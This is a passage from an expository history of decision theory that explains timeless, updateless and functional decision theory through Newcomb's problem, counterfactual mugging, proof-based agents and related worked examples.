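Between 2008 and 2010 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an artificial intelligence researcher, proposed a rule for what Drescher had decided case by case. His timeless decision theory (TDT) keeps the causal theorists' method of setting one variable in a causal graph and seeing what follows, but it sets a variable that their graphs do not contain.

### Judging a theory by its results

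Yudkowsky explained his motives in a 2008 online essay, *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, before he published timeless decision theory. "Rational agents should WIN," he wrote. He objected to starting with an idea of a reasonable choice and then finding that reasonable people end up poor. He preferred to see which agents leave with the most money and work out from them what "reasonable" should mean. He added that a player can simply take one box without believing that her choice affects its contents.

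Causal theorists also want to win, but they dispute that comparing one-boxers' winnings with two-boxers' shows who chose better. Yudkowsky tried to weaken their confidence by raising the stakes. In his version, your daughter has a disease that is 90% fatal. The clear box holds a serum with a 20% chance of curing her, and the opaque box may hold one with a 95% chance. Many readers will be more inclined to take one box here. But the example gives a causal theorist no new reason to think that leaving the weaker serum behind would help, and Yudkowsky admitted that the essay was not "a knockdown criticism" of causal decision theory.

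Yudkowsky also accepted a common complaint about his own side, that verbal arguments for one-boxing are easy to find but it is hard to develop a mathematical theory that takes one box without giving absurd advice elsewhere. In *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010), he reports that Marion Ledwig made a similar complaint in 2000. The only formal theory she knew of that took one box was Jeffrey's, which has trouble with the smoking problem.

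### Two calculators

Yudkowsky's rule begins with a gap in ordinary causal graphs. Suppose someone rolls a die, writes the result on two slips of paper, and sends one to Mongolia and the other to Neptune. A colleague at each place rolls another die and adds the result to the number on the slip. The sums are correlated, since a 12 in Mongolia means that the number on the slip is 6 and the sum on Neptune is at least 7. But once you have read the slip, you can learn nothing more about the Neptune sum from the Mongolian one. Causal graphs assume that whenever neither of two events influences the other, and you know everything that influenced both, your remaining uncertainty about one is independent of the other.

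The next example replaces the dice with two calculators, each about to multiply 678 by 987. You have inspected every transistor in both and know their exact state, but you haven't done the multiplication. Someone trustworthy tells you that the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168, and you think these equally likely. You are sure that both calculators will show the same number, so the two matching combinations have a probability of 50% each and the other two have a probability of zero. But by the usual assumption, the two displays should be independent because you know all the physical causes, and each of the four combinations should have a probability of 25%.

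Anyone who bet by the first set of probabilities would lose money. A ticket that pays $100 if Mongolia shows 669,186 and Neptune shows 669,168 would seem to be worth $25, but it can never pay. A ticket that pays $2.10 if Mongolia shows 669,186 *or* Neptune shows 669,168 would seem to be worth about $1.58, but it always pays, because exactly one of those things will happen.

Inspecting the machines further wouldn't explain the correlation, because you are missing a fact about arithmetic. Yudkowsky therefore adds a node to the graph for the result of 678 × 987, with an arrow to each display. You can't observe this node directly, but any working calculator gives you evidence about it. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, his 2009 summary of the theory, gives the example of three slightly unreliable calculators multiplying 123 by 456. If two show 56,088 and one shows 56,086, we treat the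 displays as evidence about a single correct result.

The node stands for our uncertainty about the product of the two numbers. In the graph, this uncertainty behaves just as uncertainty about a shared cause would. Yudkowsky does not claim that the product itself exists somewhere and affects the screens.

### The decision as the result of a computation

Yudkowsky's second addition concerns the causes of the player's decision. In standard causal graphs, an intervention cuts every arrow into the act, as if the act had no causes. Yudkowsky points out that real decisions do have causes, and that experimenters have to allow for this. For example, someone testing whether wet pavement causes rain should toss a coin to decide when to pour the water. If she relies on her own judgement, she may wait until the rain stops, and her decisions will then be correlated with the weather.

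TDT represents a decision as the output of a computation that the player carries out. The computation takes her beliefs, her desires and the rules of the game as inputs, and outputs either "one box" or "both boxes". Anything else that carries out the same computation must get the same output, just as the two calculators must agree.

Yudkowsky illustrates this with Andy, whose mind runs on a computer that can be copied exactly. After copying Andy, the experimenters play the copy a recording which says that they have already filled the opaque box or left it empty. They fill the real box only if the copy takes just the opaque box. The original Andy then hears the same recording and chooses. Unless the hardware fails, he must make the same choice as his copy, just as the calculators in Mongolia and on Neptune must give the same answer. Lewis and Leslie had already imagined predictors that use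 replicas. Yudkowsky adds a graph that represents the connection between the replica and the player.

In Arbital's description of the graph, the output of the player's computation affects both the prediction and the act. The prediction determines the contents of the opaque box, and the contents and the act determine the payoff. The graph still has no arrow from the act to the contents.

*Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* gives the rule for choosing in one line. With Stalnaker's sign > for "if this were so, that would be so", it tells you to pick the act A that gives the highest value of

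Σ U(O) × P((this computation yields A) > O | rest of the universe)

Here U(O) is the utility of outcome O. Gibbard and Harper's formula is almost the same, but it has A, the physical act, where TDT has "this computation yields A". To evaluate the conditional, you set the output node to A, leave everything that does not depend on that node as it was, and see what follows. Before doing this, you account for what you know about the starting state of your computation, including the beliefs and desires you bring to the problem.

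"This computation" refers to the calculation that is evaluating the formula. This self-reference does not require the player to predict her own decision before making it. She supposes each output in turn, works out its expected utility, and gives the output that has the highest.

### The boxes in numbers

Suppose the predictor has a model of the player's computation that gives the wrong output 1% of the time. If the output node is set to "one box", the player takes one box and the predictor foresees this with probability 0.99, so the expected payoff is $990,000. If the node is set to "both boxes", the prediction changes along with the act, and the expected payoff is $11,000. TDT therefore recommends taking one box.

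CDT applies the same operation to a different node, the act. Setting the act cuts the arrow from the output to the act, so the prediction doesn't change. The probability of a full box is then q for both options, and taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more. EDT gets the same two figures as TDT, but by treating the act as evidence. The two theories agree here because the act is evidence about the box only through the player's computation.

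*Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* also argues that CDT can produce bad forecasts. Suppose half of all opaque boxes are full, and a causal player therefore sets q to one half. She expects $501,000 from taking both boxes, although people who take both average $11,000. This is a fair criticism of a careless causal player, but she can correct her forecast and still take both boxes. In the 2010 paper's own graph of causal reasoning, the player knows that the predictor has recognised her as a causal theorist. She is certain the opaque box is empty, and she takes both because $1,000 is better than nothing.

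### Chewing gum

To see whether TDT avoids EDT's trouble with smoking, Yudkowsky tells a story about chewing gum. He avoids tobacco because smoking really does cause cancer, and readers find that hard to put out of their minds. In his story, researchers find that people who chew gum are much more likely to die of throat abscesses. A second study then identifies a gene, CGTA, that makes people prone to abscesses and also makes them likely to chew gum. The gum itself kills the bacteria responsible. The second study gives these death rates:

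| | Chews gum | Does not chew gum |
|---|---|---|
| Has the gene | 89% | 99% |
| Lacks the gene | 8% | 11% |

The paper also says that 90% of all chewers and 10% of everyone else die, but those figures cannot be right. No group of chewers could have a death rate above 89%, and no group of abstainers could have one below 11%. The slip doesn't affect the argument, and it is easy to supply consistent figures. Suppose half the population chews gum, and that 90% of chewers and 10% of abstainers have the gene. Then:

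- among chewers, 0.9 × 89% + 0.1 × 8% = 80.9% die
- among abstainers, 0.1 × 99% + 0.9 × 11% = 19.8% die

Without the tickle defence, EDT compares these two figures and recommends giving up gum. CDT sets the act and leaves the probability of having the gene at its overall value of 50%. Chewing then carries a risk of 0.5 × 89% + 0.5 × 8% = 48.5%, and abstaining a risk of 0.5 × 99% + 0.5 × 11% = 55%, so CDT recommends chewing. It would do so whatever share of people had the gene, because gum lowers the risk by 10 percentage points for those who have it and 3 points for those who don't.

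TDT agrees with CDT. The gene comes before the player's computation in the graph. It may affect how much she likes gum, and so what she decides, but her decision played no part in whether she has the gene. Setting the output node therefore leaves the probability of the gene at 50%, and the risks are again 48.5% and 55%. In Newcomb's problem, the prediction comes after the output node, so it varies with the output.

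| | Chance of a full box if you take one / both | Chance of the gene if you chew / abstain | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | 99% / 1% | 90% / 10% | One box, no gum |
| CDT | the same for both | 50% / 50% | Both boxes, gum |
| TDT | 99% / 1% | 50% / 50% | One box, gum |

Timeless decision theory (TDT) supplies the general procedure that Drescher lacked, in which whatever depends on the output of your computation varies with your choice and everything else stays fixed. It also makes Mackie's question about how the predictor works more important. A predictor that forecast choices from a gene, without considering how the player reasons, could be right 99% of the time and still give a TDT player no reason to leave the $1,000.

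### The same sums with ice cream

The gum case differs from Newcomb's problem in its stakes as well as its structure, and the stakes might explain why people answer the two differently. In 1993 Nozick suggested that people weigh evidential and causal utility together, and that they take one box because the evidential stake is a million dollars and the causal stake is only a thousand.

Yudkowsky invented Newcomb's Soda, which has the same stakes as Newcomb's problem. A clinical trial gives each participant one of two sodas at random. One causes an unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream, and the other for vanilla. Each participant then chooses an ice cream, and those who eat vanilla get an extra $1,000. When the trial ends, everyone who drank the soda that causes the desire for chocolate receives $1 million. Of the people who chose each flavour, 90% had drunk the matching soda.

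Under EDT, chocolate is worth 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000, and vanilla is worth 0.1 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $101,000. These are also the values of one-boxing and two-boxing, respectively, when the predictor is right 90% of the time. A person who weighs the two kinds of utility should therefore choose chocolate if she takes one box. CDT and TDT both recommend vanilla, because her choice of ice cream does not affect which soda she drank, and the researchers did not assign the sodas by modelling her decision.

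Yudkowsky put both problems to four friends who had not heard of Newcomb's problem. One took both boxes and chose vanilla. The other three took one box and also chose vanilla, though one of them first said chocolate. Four people are too few to show what most people think, but their answers show that someone can take one box without following EDT or Nozick's mixture.

Yudkowsky also asked what a player would commit to in advance. If she could bind herself before the prediction, both EDT and CDT would tell her to commit to taking one box. If she could bind herself before drinking the soda, both would tell her to commit to eating vanilla, since a commitment made then is no evidence about which soda she will get. Followers of CDT later regret the first commitment, and followers of EDT regret the second. TDT recommends the same choice in advance and when the time comes to choose. Nozick had challenged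 others to say how Newcomb's problem differs from the gene case, and Yudkowsky answered that a causal theorist has reason to commit to one box before the prediction but never has reason to commit to giving up gum.

### A program that would rewrite itself

The argument about resolutions becomes more pressing for a machine that can change its own code. Suppose an artificial intelligence follows CDT and expects to meet Newcomb's predictor next week. It can leave its program alone or add a rule to take only the opaque box in that game. Adding the rule *causes* the predictor to fill the box, so CDT itself recommends the change.

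Yudkowsky calls a decision procedure reflectively inconsistent if an agent who uses it would rather have a different one. CDT is reflectively inconsistent for anyone who expects to play Newcomb's game and cares only about the money. An agent that values causal reasoning for its own sake, more than any prize, would not want to change.

The rewrite is worthwhile only for predictions that it can influence. Suppose the machine rewrites itself at noon, after one predictor examined it at eleven and before another examines it at one. By CDT's standards, nothing the machine does at noon can affect the first forecast, so the best new program takes both boxes in the first game and one box in the second. A TDT program takes one box in both. Yudkowsky writes that a causal agent who makes a fully general resolution turns herself "wholly" into an agent who always takes one box in such games, but this is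 true only if she makes it before any predictor has studied her. He recognises the limit elsewhere in the paper, where a one-boxer has to reach the causal agent before the predictor does. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* describes the rewritten program as "a crippled and inelegant form of TDT".

### Wrong, or only costly?

Causal theorists can accept all of this, since they already agreed that it pays to become a one-boxer before the prediction is made. They still deny that one-boxing is rational once the box is sealed.

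Yudkowsky does not think that wanting a different decision procedure always counts against the one you have, since someone could always threaten you into choosing whichever option comes first alphabetically. He first calls a problem fair if doing worse than others in it reflects badly on an agent's rationality, but on its own this definition assumes what he has to prove. He then offers a more useful test, based on what determines the payoff.

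In an *action-determined* problem, the only thing about the agent that affects the payoff is what she has actually done. In a *decision-determined* problem, the payoff may also depend on what she is going to decide, and therefore on an accurate prediction, but not on how she reaches the decision. Newcomb's problem is decision-determined if we drop Nozick's rule that the predictor leaves the box empty for people who toss a coin. That rule makes the payoff depend on how people choose, so Yudkowsky lets the predictor foresee the coin toss as well. No agent does better than a causal one in action-determined problems, but one-boxers do better in some decision-determined ones.

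A causal theorist could say that only action-determined problems are fair, which would bring back the original disagreement. Yudkowsky answers that the wider class includes the narrower one, and that an agent loses nothing by taking predictions into account where there are none. He also thinks we meet such problems in ordinary life. He borrows an example from Parfit in which you are stranded in a desert and a selfish driver will rescue you only if he expects you to pay him once you are home. In Yudkowsky's version, the rescue would use $20 of food and petrol and you would pay $100. You cannot lie convincingly, and if you follow CDT you will not pay once you are safe, so the driver leaves you there. Real people are harder to read, but a slight blush might affect what the driver does. CDT can account for reputation alone, since protecting it is an ordinary effect of keeping your word. It has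 difficulty when other people can detect something about your future choice that your past behaviour doesn't show.

He also argues that CDT can recommend paying to avoid information. In one version of the game, a perfect predictor fills the box beforehand in 90% of cases and waits to see your choice in the other 10%. If you don't know which case you are in, CDT recommends one box, because a 10% chance of causing a million-dollar prize is worth far more than $1,000. The predictor foresees this, so you always get the million. Suppose that, before the predictor acts, a friend offers to tell you which case it will be. If you accept, you will take both boxes and get only $1,000 whenever you hear that the box will be filled first, and you will still get the million in the other 10% of cases. Accepting is therefore worth 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $1,000,000 = $100,900. That is $899,100 less than you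 would get without the information, so a causal player should pay up to that amount to avoid being told.

Yudkowsky considers this a terrible sign in a decision theory. It weakens the causal theorist's claim to an advantage over EDT, whose followers would pay to keep a friend from telling them what is in the box. The causal theorist can reply that she is paying to affect the predictor and does not object to the truth itself. That reply is consistent, though an evidential player could say something similar about her own case.

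A reader's comment under *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* described a case in which CDT does better than TDT. You submit a program to play a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 5, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 6 while a lone cooperator gets 0. The other programs all follow TDT. Each is told which program you submitted, but assigns equal probability to facing your program or another TDT program. If you submit a CDT program, a TDT program calculates an expected payoff of 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 0 = 2.5 from cooperating, but only 1 from defecting, because the other TDT programs would defect too. It therefore cooperates, while your CDT program defects and gets 6. A TDT program would have got 5. So even a follower of TDT should submit a CDT program, and if she had to play in person for large enough stakes, she should rewrite herself to follow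 CDT.

The reply to this comment was that the example falls outside the class of problems Yudkowsky's claim covers, because the other programs respond to *how* yours decides as well as to what it decides. This is correct, but causal theorists make much the same defence when they say that Newcomb's problem is unfair to them. Each theory passes the test of self-modification on its own class of problems but can fail it on a wider one.

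The argument therefore shows that CDT has a drawback, and that an agent who expected to meet predictors would not choose to keep CDT. Showing that two-boxing is a mistake would take a further premise, that a choice is rational only if it comes from a procedure worth having. Gauthier relied on a similar premise about dispositions, and causal theorists reject it. Yudkowsky writes that he cannot say he has shown CDT to be "irrational", and leaves readers to judge how much reflective inconsistency matters. Someone designing a machine that no predictor has yet examined has less need to settle the question, because under both CDT and TDT she should build one that takes a single box in future games.

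### How much of the magic is left

TDT gives one-boxers a clear answer to the charge that they think they can change the past. In its graph, the act does not influence the contents of the box, so if an outside force moved the player's hand at the last moment, the contents would stay the same. The prediction and the act match because both depend on the result of one computation. The theory is "timeless" in that this result, like the product of 678 and 987, has no date. It can therefore affect a forecast made yesterday without anything travelling back in time.

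A player also doesn't need any strange belief about causes to take one box. Yudkowsky imagines an agent called Gloria who lists the average payoff for people who make each decision, then makes the decision with the highest average. She could be a short computer program with no beliefs about whether her choice affects the box. A two-boxer who accuses her of believing in magic is assuming that she reasons as he does, and so would take one box only because of a false belief.

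Nozick's complaint was that one-boxers try to improve something already settled by producing a sign of it. TDT answers part of this complaint. A player who follows it does not always pursue good signs: she chews gum and eats vanilla ice cream although both are bad news. But she does treat the output of her computation as something for her to set, even though the predictor may have worked it out yesterday. Lewis could have accepted the whole graph as a description of why predictions come true and still insisted that the player should set the node for her act, not the one for the output. The graph makes this disagreement precise, but the case for setting the output still rests on the arguments about results and self-modification. Setting the output also requires the player to suppose that a computation gives an output it may not in fact give, and later critics questioned whether such suppositions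 make sense.

### What the theory left undefined

The formula requires probabilities for the results of computations that nobody has yet carried out. Yudkowsky did not say how to assign them, and suggested that for now one could "ask a human mathematician". In the calculator example, someone tells you the two possible answers, but an agent facing an unfamiliar calculation would need a general method.

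TDT also had no procedure for drawing the graph. The graph is easy to draw for Andy, because his copy carries out exactly the same computation, but Nozick's visitor from another planet only measures the player's brain and applies a theory of psychology. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* lists two kinds of computation that TDT still needed a way to represent, those that are only loosely correlated and those that reason about another computation without running it in full. Most realistic predictors would be of these kinds. The 99% in the worked example depends on the predictor's success coming from modelling the player's computation. If part of that success came from noticing some trait that merely accompanies one-boxing, the figure would be lower, and TDT in 2010 had no method for separating the two.

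Yudkowsky replied that CDT was worse off, because its defenders simply take as given what would happen if you acted differently. He claimed that, with the graph set up correctly, TDT would solve 95% of the Newcomb-like problems he had seen in the literature. That is a large condition, because to draw the graph correctly, someone must already decide whether the prediction or the gene varies with the choice. His argument for reflective consistency also had a gap, because nobody had a formal way to calculate the expected utility of adopting one decision procedure instead of another, and he could compare procedures only one problem at a time.

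He also had not fully worked out what happens when several TDT agents try to respond to one another's reasoning, particularly which of them in effect moves first. He thought Wei Dai and Vladimir Nesov, who were discussing these questions with him online, might already have solved another of the theory's open problems with an approach they called updateless decision theory.

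## 2009 to 2020: updateless and functional decision theory

In timeless decision theory (TDT), a prediction can vary with the player's choice, but the player still takes what she has observed as given. This causes no problem in the standard game, where she can't see into the opaque box, but it matters when, before choosing, she learns something that depended on a prediction of her choice. Under two later theories, updateless decision theory (UDT) and functional decision theory (FDT), she should compare her options as if she had not yet learned it.

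### A coin that has already landed

*Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov 2009) describes the simplest case of this kind. Omega, a predictor that never lies, tells you that it tossed a fair coin, that the coin landed tails, and asks you for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, provided it predicted that you would hand over the $100 on tails.

Nesov ruled out the usual reasons for paying, so if you pay, you lose $100 and get nothing for it. You will never meet Omega again, so a reputation for paying is worth nothing. You had not heard of the game before the toss, so you could not have signed a contract to pay. He also stipulated that the coin lands tails in nearly all of the parallel worlds that some physicists believe in, so hardly any other version of you collects the $10,000.

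But compare the two policies as they looked before the toss:

- paying on tails averages 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950
- refusing on tails averages $0

Paying can be the better policy even if Omega's predictions are imperfect. If Omega is right with probability p about both payers and refusers, paying yields 5,000p − 50 on average and refusing yields 5,000(1 − p), so paying is better whenever p is above 0.505.

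The LessWrong article *Updateless Decision Theory* points out that followers of CDT and EDT would agree to the deal if someone offered it before the coin toss. But they refuse once the coin has landed tails. TDT has the same difficulty. The player's output affects Omega's prediction, but the prediction affects her winnings only if the coin lands heads, and she knows it landed tails. Yudkowsky included the mugging in a 2009 post on problems he could not solve with TDT.

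Readers who commented on *Counterfactual Mugging* disagreed about what to do. One would have accepted the deal before the toss, when the chances were even, but wrote, "Now that they're 1 and 0, I have no reason to agree." Another, who worked on AI, replied that any agent that refuses in such situations will rewrite itself to pay. This is the argument from self-modification again, and it has the same limit. An agent that cares only about money gains from rewriting itself only while it might still win the $10,000.

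The case for paying is stronger in a symmetric version. Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then gives you $10,000 if it predicts that you would have paid if the coin had landed the other way. Someone who always pays gains $9,900 whatever the coin does, while someone who always refuses gets nothing, so refusing is worse for certain and not just on average. In Nesov's original case, however, a person who pays on tails still finishes $100 poorer than one who refuses on tails.

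### Seeing the million

Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes shows the same difficulty. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the predictor puts $1 million in the larger box only if it expects the player to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. Suppose it is right 99% of the time. The player could follow any of four policies:

| If the larger box is full | If the larger box is empty | Average winnings |
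|---|---|---|
| Leave the $1,000 | Take the $1,000 | $990,010 |
| Leave the $1,000 | Leave the $1,000 | $990,000 |
| Take both | Take the $1,000 | $11,000 |
| Take both | Leave the $1,000 | $10,010 |

As in Gibbard and Harper's version, a player who follows CDT or EDT takes both boxes when she sees the million. She therefore follows the third policy, although she would have picked the first if she could have chosen a policy before the prediction.

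In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz argues that leaving the visible $1,000 is a mistake here. He considers it rational to take both boxes because doing so guarantees $1,000 more than taking one, even though most people who take both leave with only $1,000.

### Dai's updateless agent

Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory*, posted in August 2009, treats the agent as a computer program with access to its own source code, S, and an input, X, containing all its memories and sensory data. To choose an output, the program considers what would follow if S returned each possible output whenever it received X. As in TDT, any equivalent program, including a predictor's model of the agent, would return the same output.

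In most decision theories, an agent updates before it chooses. On seeing tails, it discards the worlds where the coin landed heads and scales up the probabilities of the rest. Dai's agent instead weighs all the worlds by its prior, the probabilities it started with, and ignores a world only if nothing there depends on what it would do with input X. In the mugging, the heads world depends on this because Omega works out in that world what the agent would do on tails.

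Dai wrote the mugging as a short program in which the agent starts with $100. If it pays on tails, it ends with nothing on tails and $10,100 on heads, an average of $5,050. If it refuses, it ends with $100 either way. The difference in averages is $4,950, as in Nesov's calculation.

Dai used an urn holding five red balls and five white ones to show how an agent that never updates can still learn. Before each draw, the agent states a probability that the next ball will be red, and it scores more points for greater accuracy. The best policy is to answer with the share of red balls among those left, which is 5/10 at first, 4/9 after one red ball, and so on. An agent that updated would give the same answers. The updateless agent responds to evidence because its policy prescribes different outputs for different inputs, while its prior stays the same.

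In this first version, the agent chose only the output for the input it had received. That can go wrong when several copies need to do different things. Suppose one copy receives input 1 and another receives input 2. Each must answer A or B, and each gets $10 if their answers differ. A copy that considers only its own answer has to guess the other's, and since they reason alike, both may say A. A comment on *UDT1.01* describes such an agent as acting as if its choice were independent of everyone else's, instead of teaming up with its alternate selves.

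In February 2010 Dai changed the theory so that the agent chooses a whole policy. The two copies compare four policies, two of which earn the money: "A on 1, B on 2" and "B on 1, A on 2". Both copies rank the policies the same way and break the tie by the same rule, so both choose, say, the first. Each then gives the answer that policy assigns to its own input.

McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives the revised rule as a formula. The expected utility of a policy f is

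EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

Here E is a complete history of how the worlds the agent cares about might unfold, U(E) is the utility of that history, and M(f, E) is the probability that E would result if the agent adopted f. The agent finds the policy with the highest score and does what it prescribes for the input the agent receives. The calculation doesn't use the input, so the agent needs to do it only once.

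A similar idea had occurred to Josh von Korff, a physics student at Berkeley, whose work the philosopher Kenny Easwaran described in 2007. Von Korff proposed that you plan all your future decisions now, to maximise your expected utility as you see it now, and then stick to the plan. According to the comments on *Counterfactual Mugging*, he arrived at this while looking for a procedure under which you would take one box in Newcomb's problem and still smoke in the smoking case.

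UDT's recommendations depend heavily on the prior. One of Nesov's readers invented "No-mega", who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. Let n be the chance, before you meet either, that you will meet No-mega and not Omega. A policy of paying is then worth 4,950(1 − n) and a policy of refusing is worth 10,000n, so refusing is better once n exceeds about 0.33. An updateless agent must still take No-mega into account after Omega appears, when an updating agent could ignore it. Defenders of paying replied that for every imaginary being who rewards refusal, another is equally likely to reward payment, so the two cancel out. This is plausible for beings that no one has reason to expect. But an agent with better evidence about which predictors exist would have to include it in its prior, and UDT does not specify where a prior should come from.

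UDT also needs the probabilities M(f, E) of what would follow if a computation gave a particular output. Dai assumed that the agent has a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that supplies them, and called reasoning under this kind of uncertainty an open problem.

### Choosing by proof

In 2010 contributors to the same online discussions tried to replace that intuition with formal proof. Their approach also uses no causal graphs, so nobody has to decide where to draw the arrows.

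The agent is a program called A, and Newcomb's game is a program called U that returns the player's winnings. U runs A twice, first to make the prediction and then to make the choice. A has the code of both programs and searches all proofs up to some length, in a formal system of arithmetic, for statements of the form "if A returns this act, then U returns this amount". It then returns the act with the highest amount it has found.

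If A returns "one box", it does so both times, so the predictor fills the opaque box, the player takes that box alone, and U returns $1,000,000. If A returns "both boxes", the predictor leaves the opaque box empty and U returns $1,000. Both arguments are short proofs, so the agent finds them and takes one box. The prediction varies with the choice because the same program produces both. If the predictor used a different program, the agent would first need a proof that this program always gives the same answer as its own.

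This method has a weakness because, in formal logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false. If the agent will take one box, then "if A returns 'both boxes', U returns minus a billion dollars" is true, and so is the same statement with plus a billion. An agent that could prove it will not perform some act could therefore prove anything about the results of that act.

This can mislead an agent even in a trivial choice between a $5 note and a $10 note. Suppose it looks for a proof that taking the $5 would bring more money than taking the $10. If it finds one, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. Now consider the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0":

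1. Suppose the agent can find a proof of the statement. Then it takes the $5.
2. The first half of the statement is then true, because the agent gets $5.
3. The second half is also true, because the agent does not take the $10.
4. So if the statement is provable, it is true.

The formal system can carry out this reasoning about itself. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" can also prove S. An agent that searches long enough therefore finds the proof and takes the $5. The proof is valid, but the claim that leads the agent to reject the $10 is true only because the agent rejects the $10.

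One repair is to have the agent first search for a proof that it will not perform some act, and perform that act at once if it finds one. If the formal system is reliable, the search can't find such a proof, because the agent would then perform the act and make the proof's conclusion false. This blocks the bad argument in simple cases. But the agent still has no general way to judge what would happen if its computation gave a different output from the one it actually gives, especially when the consequences are too uncertain to prove.

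### The rule of functional decision theory

In 2017, Yudkowsky and Soares returned to graphs. Their rule for FDT is to perform the act a that gives the highest value of

E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

V is the payoff and E its expected value. P stands for the agent's probabilities, G for her graph and x for what she has observed. "FDT(P, G, x)" is a node for the output that this decision procedure gives when it receives P, G and x, and "do" marks an intervention. The matching formula for CDT is

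E(V | do(Act = a), Obs = x)

The formulas differ in two ways. First, FDT, like TDT, sets the output of the decision procedure, whereas CDT sets the physical act. Second, a follower of CDT updates on x, whereas a follower of FDT uses x only to pick which node to set. If she sees a full box, for example, she sets the output for "full". The second difference incorporates Dai's idea, and *Cheating Death in Damascus* calls FDT a generalisation of UDT as well as a successor to TDT.

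The arrows in G represent what Yudkowsky and Soares call subjunctive dependence. When two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of both subjunctively depends on that function. Causal dependence is a special case. If a scribe in Paris copies down what a calculator displays, she would have written something different if the display had been different. Correlation alone is not enough for subjunctive dependence. If the Paris calculator and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, replacing the Paris one with a green one would leave the Tokyo one pink.

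The two calculators would give the same answer without a shared cause, such as the history of engineering on Earth. Calculators built by humans and by aliens on opposite sides of the universe would give the same answer to 6,288 + 1,048, even if the two species had discovered arithmetic independently.

Applied to the transparent boxes, the rule has the strange result that a player who sees a full box leaves the $1,000 in front of her. When she considers taking both boxes, she imagines her procedure giving that output for "full". The predictor would then probably have foreseen it and left the box empty, so she imagines a world in which she never saw the million. She therefore compares about $990,000 for taking one box with at most $11,000 for taking both, as in the table of policies.

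Strictly, the rule chooses an act for one observation, not a whole policy. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version that chooses policies, but they leave it out of the paper for simplicity because they think the difference matters only in some problems with several agents. One example is the problem of the two copies who must give different answers, where setting the output for input 1 does not by itself coordinate it with the output for input 2.

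Like TDT, FDT requires the player to suppose that a function gives an output it does not give, which is as impossible as 6,288 + 1,048 not equalling 7,336. Yudkowsky and Soares consider avoiding this by asking, "What if I used a different decision procedure?" They reject the idea because the predictor has modelled the procedure the player actually uses. For the prediction to match her choice, she would still have to imagine that procedure behaving differently. They regard the difficulty as technical, since mathematicians often reason about conjectures that may turn out to be impossible. But they have no method for discovering the arrows of G from evidence, which they say is perhaps the theory's largest open problem.

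### Smoking and termites

The smoking case fits awkwardly into FDT because the gene is supposed to influence the choice, but a function's inputs settle its output, and a gene can't change that. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore let the gene determine how much the agent enjoys smoking, and suppose that she doesn't know which preferences she has. She smokes, because smoking doesn't affect whether she has the gene and is worth $1,000 to her if she enjoys it. They concede that an agent so ignorant of her own desires is contrived, and recommend that philosophers drop the example.

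They instead use a case called XOR Blackmail, after the logical term for "exactly one of two". A homeowner hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and writes her a letter asking for $1,000. The predictor sends the letter only if exactly one of these holds: she has no termites and will pay, or she has termites and will not pay.

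Once the letter arrives, paying is good news because it means that there are no termites, so EDT recommends it. The tickle defence doesn't help, since an evidential player pays even if she knows her own beliefs and desires perfectly. But if 1% of houses have termites (a figure invented for this example), someone who would pay loses 0.01 × $1,000,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $10,990 on average, while someone who would refuse loses $10,000. CDT and FDT both recommend refusing, because in their graphs neither the act nor the output of the procedure affects the infestation.

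This is a cleaner objection to EDT than the smoking lesion problem, although updating is partly to blame. An EDT agent who could choose her policy before any letter arrived would also decide to refuse.

### The hitchhiker in the desert

FDT differs from both older theories in Parfit's hitchhiker, the desert rescue problem that Yudkowsky had used to defend TDT. In the 2017 version, the driver asks for $1,000, to be paid when they reach the city, and can tell with 99% accuracy whether the traveller will pay. Dying in the desert is as bad as losing $1,000,000.

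EDT, like CDT, recommends refusing to pay once the traveller is safe, so the driver almost always leaves followers of either theory behind.

A follower of FDT compares what would happen if her procedure gave each output for the observation "I am in the city". Suppose the driver's 1% error rate applies to honest and dishonest travellers alike:

- if the output is "pay", she expects to lose 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990
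- if the output is "refuse", she expects to lose 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000

She pays, even though she is already safe, and a driver who can foresee that gives her the lift.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this is the transparent-box problem with a different story. The rescue corresponds to the million, and being in the city corresponds to seeing the full box. They ask why some philosophers would pay the driver but take both boxes. They suggest that the vivid picture of money left on a table distorts the judgement about the boxes, or that a moral debt to the driver influences the judgement about paying.

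The moral explanation is not much help to FDT's defenders. A causal theorist can agree that the traveller should pay if she cares about keeping promises or repaying someone who saved her life, because paying then has an ordinary benefit. The intuition supports FDT only if we still think she should pay when gratitude, honesty and reputation play no part. She would then be handing over $1,000 for a rescue that she can no longer lose, which is about as hard to accept as leaving the visible $1,000.

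Their other argument is that a player who would have bound herself in advance should act as if she had done so. This resolves a difficulty in Burgess's account, which is what a player should do if she first hears of the game when the sealed boxes are in front of her. According to FDT, she does not need to have resolved earlier to take one box, because her decision procedure gave the same output when the predictor modelled it. Causal theorists reject this argument for the same reason they reject Gauthier's.

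### Cheating Death

Soares and the philosopher Benjamin Levinstein presented *Cheating Death in Damascus* in 2017 and published it in 2020. They think intuitions about Newcomb's problem are too divided to support either side, so they look for examples on which most readers will agree.

They start from a version of Death in Damascus in which Death predicts perfectly, survival is worth $1,000 and the trip to Aleppo costs $1. On James Joyce's account, a man who follows CDT deliberates until the two options look equally good, as in Richter's version. Here that happens when he is 50.05% confident that he will stay in Damascus. If he then chooses by a mental coin toss that Death can foresee, he dies in either city, and about half the time he has also wasted a dollar on the trip.

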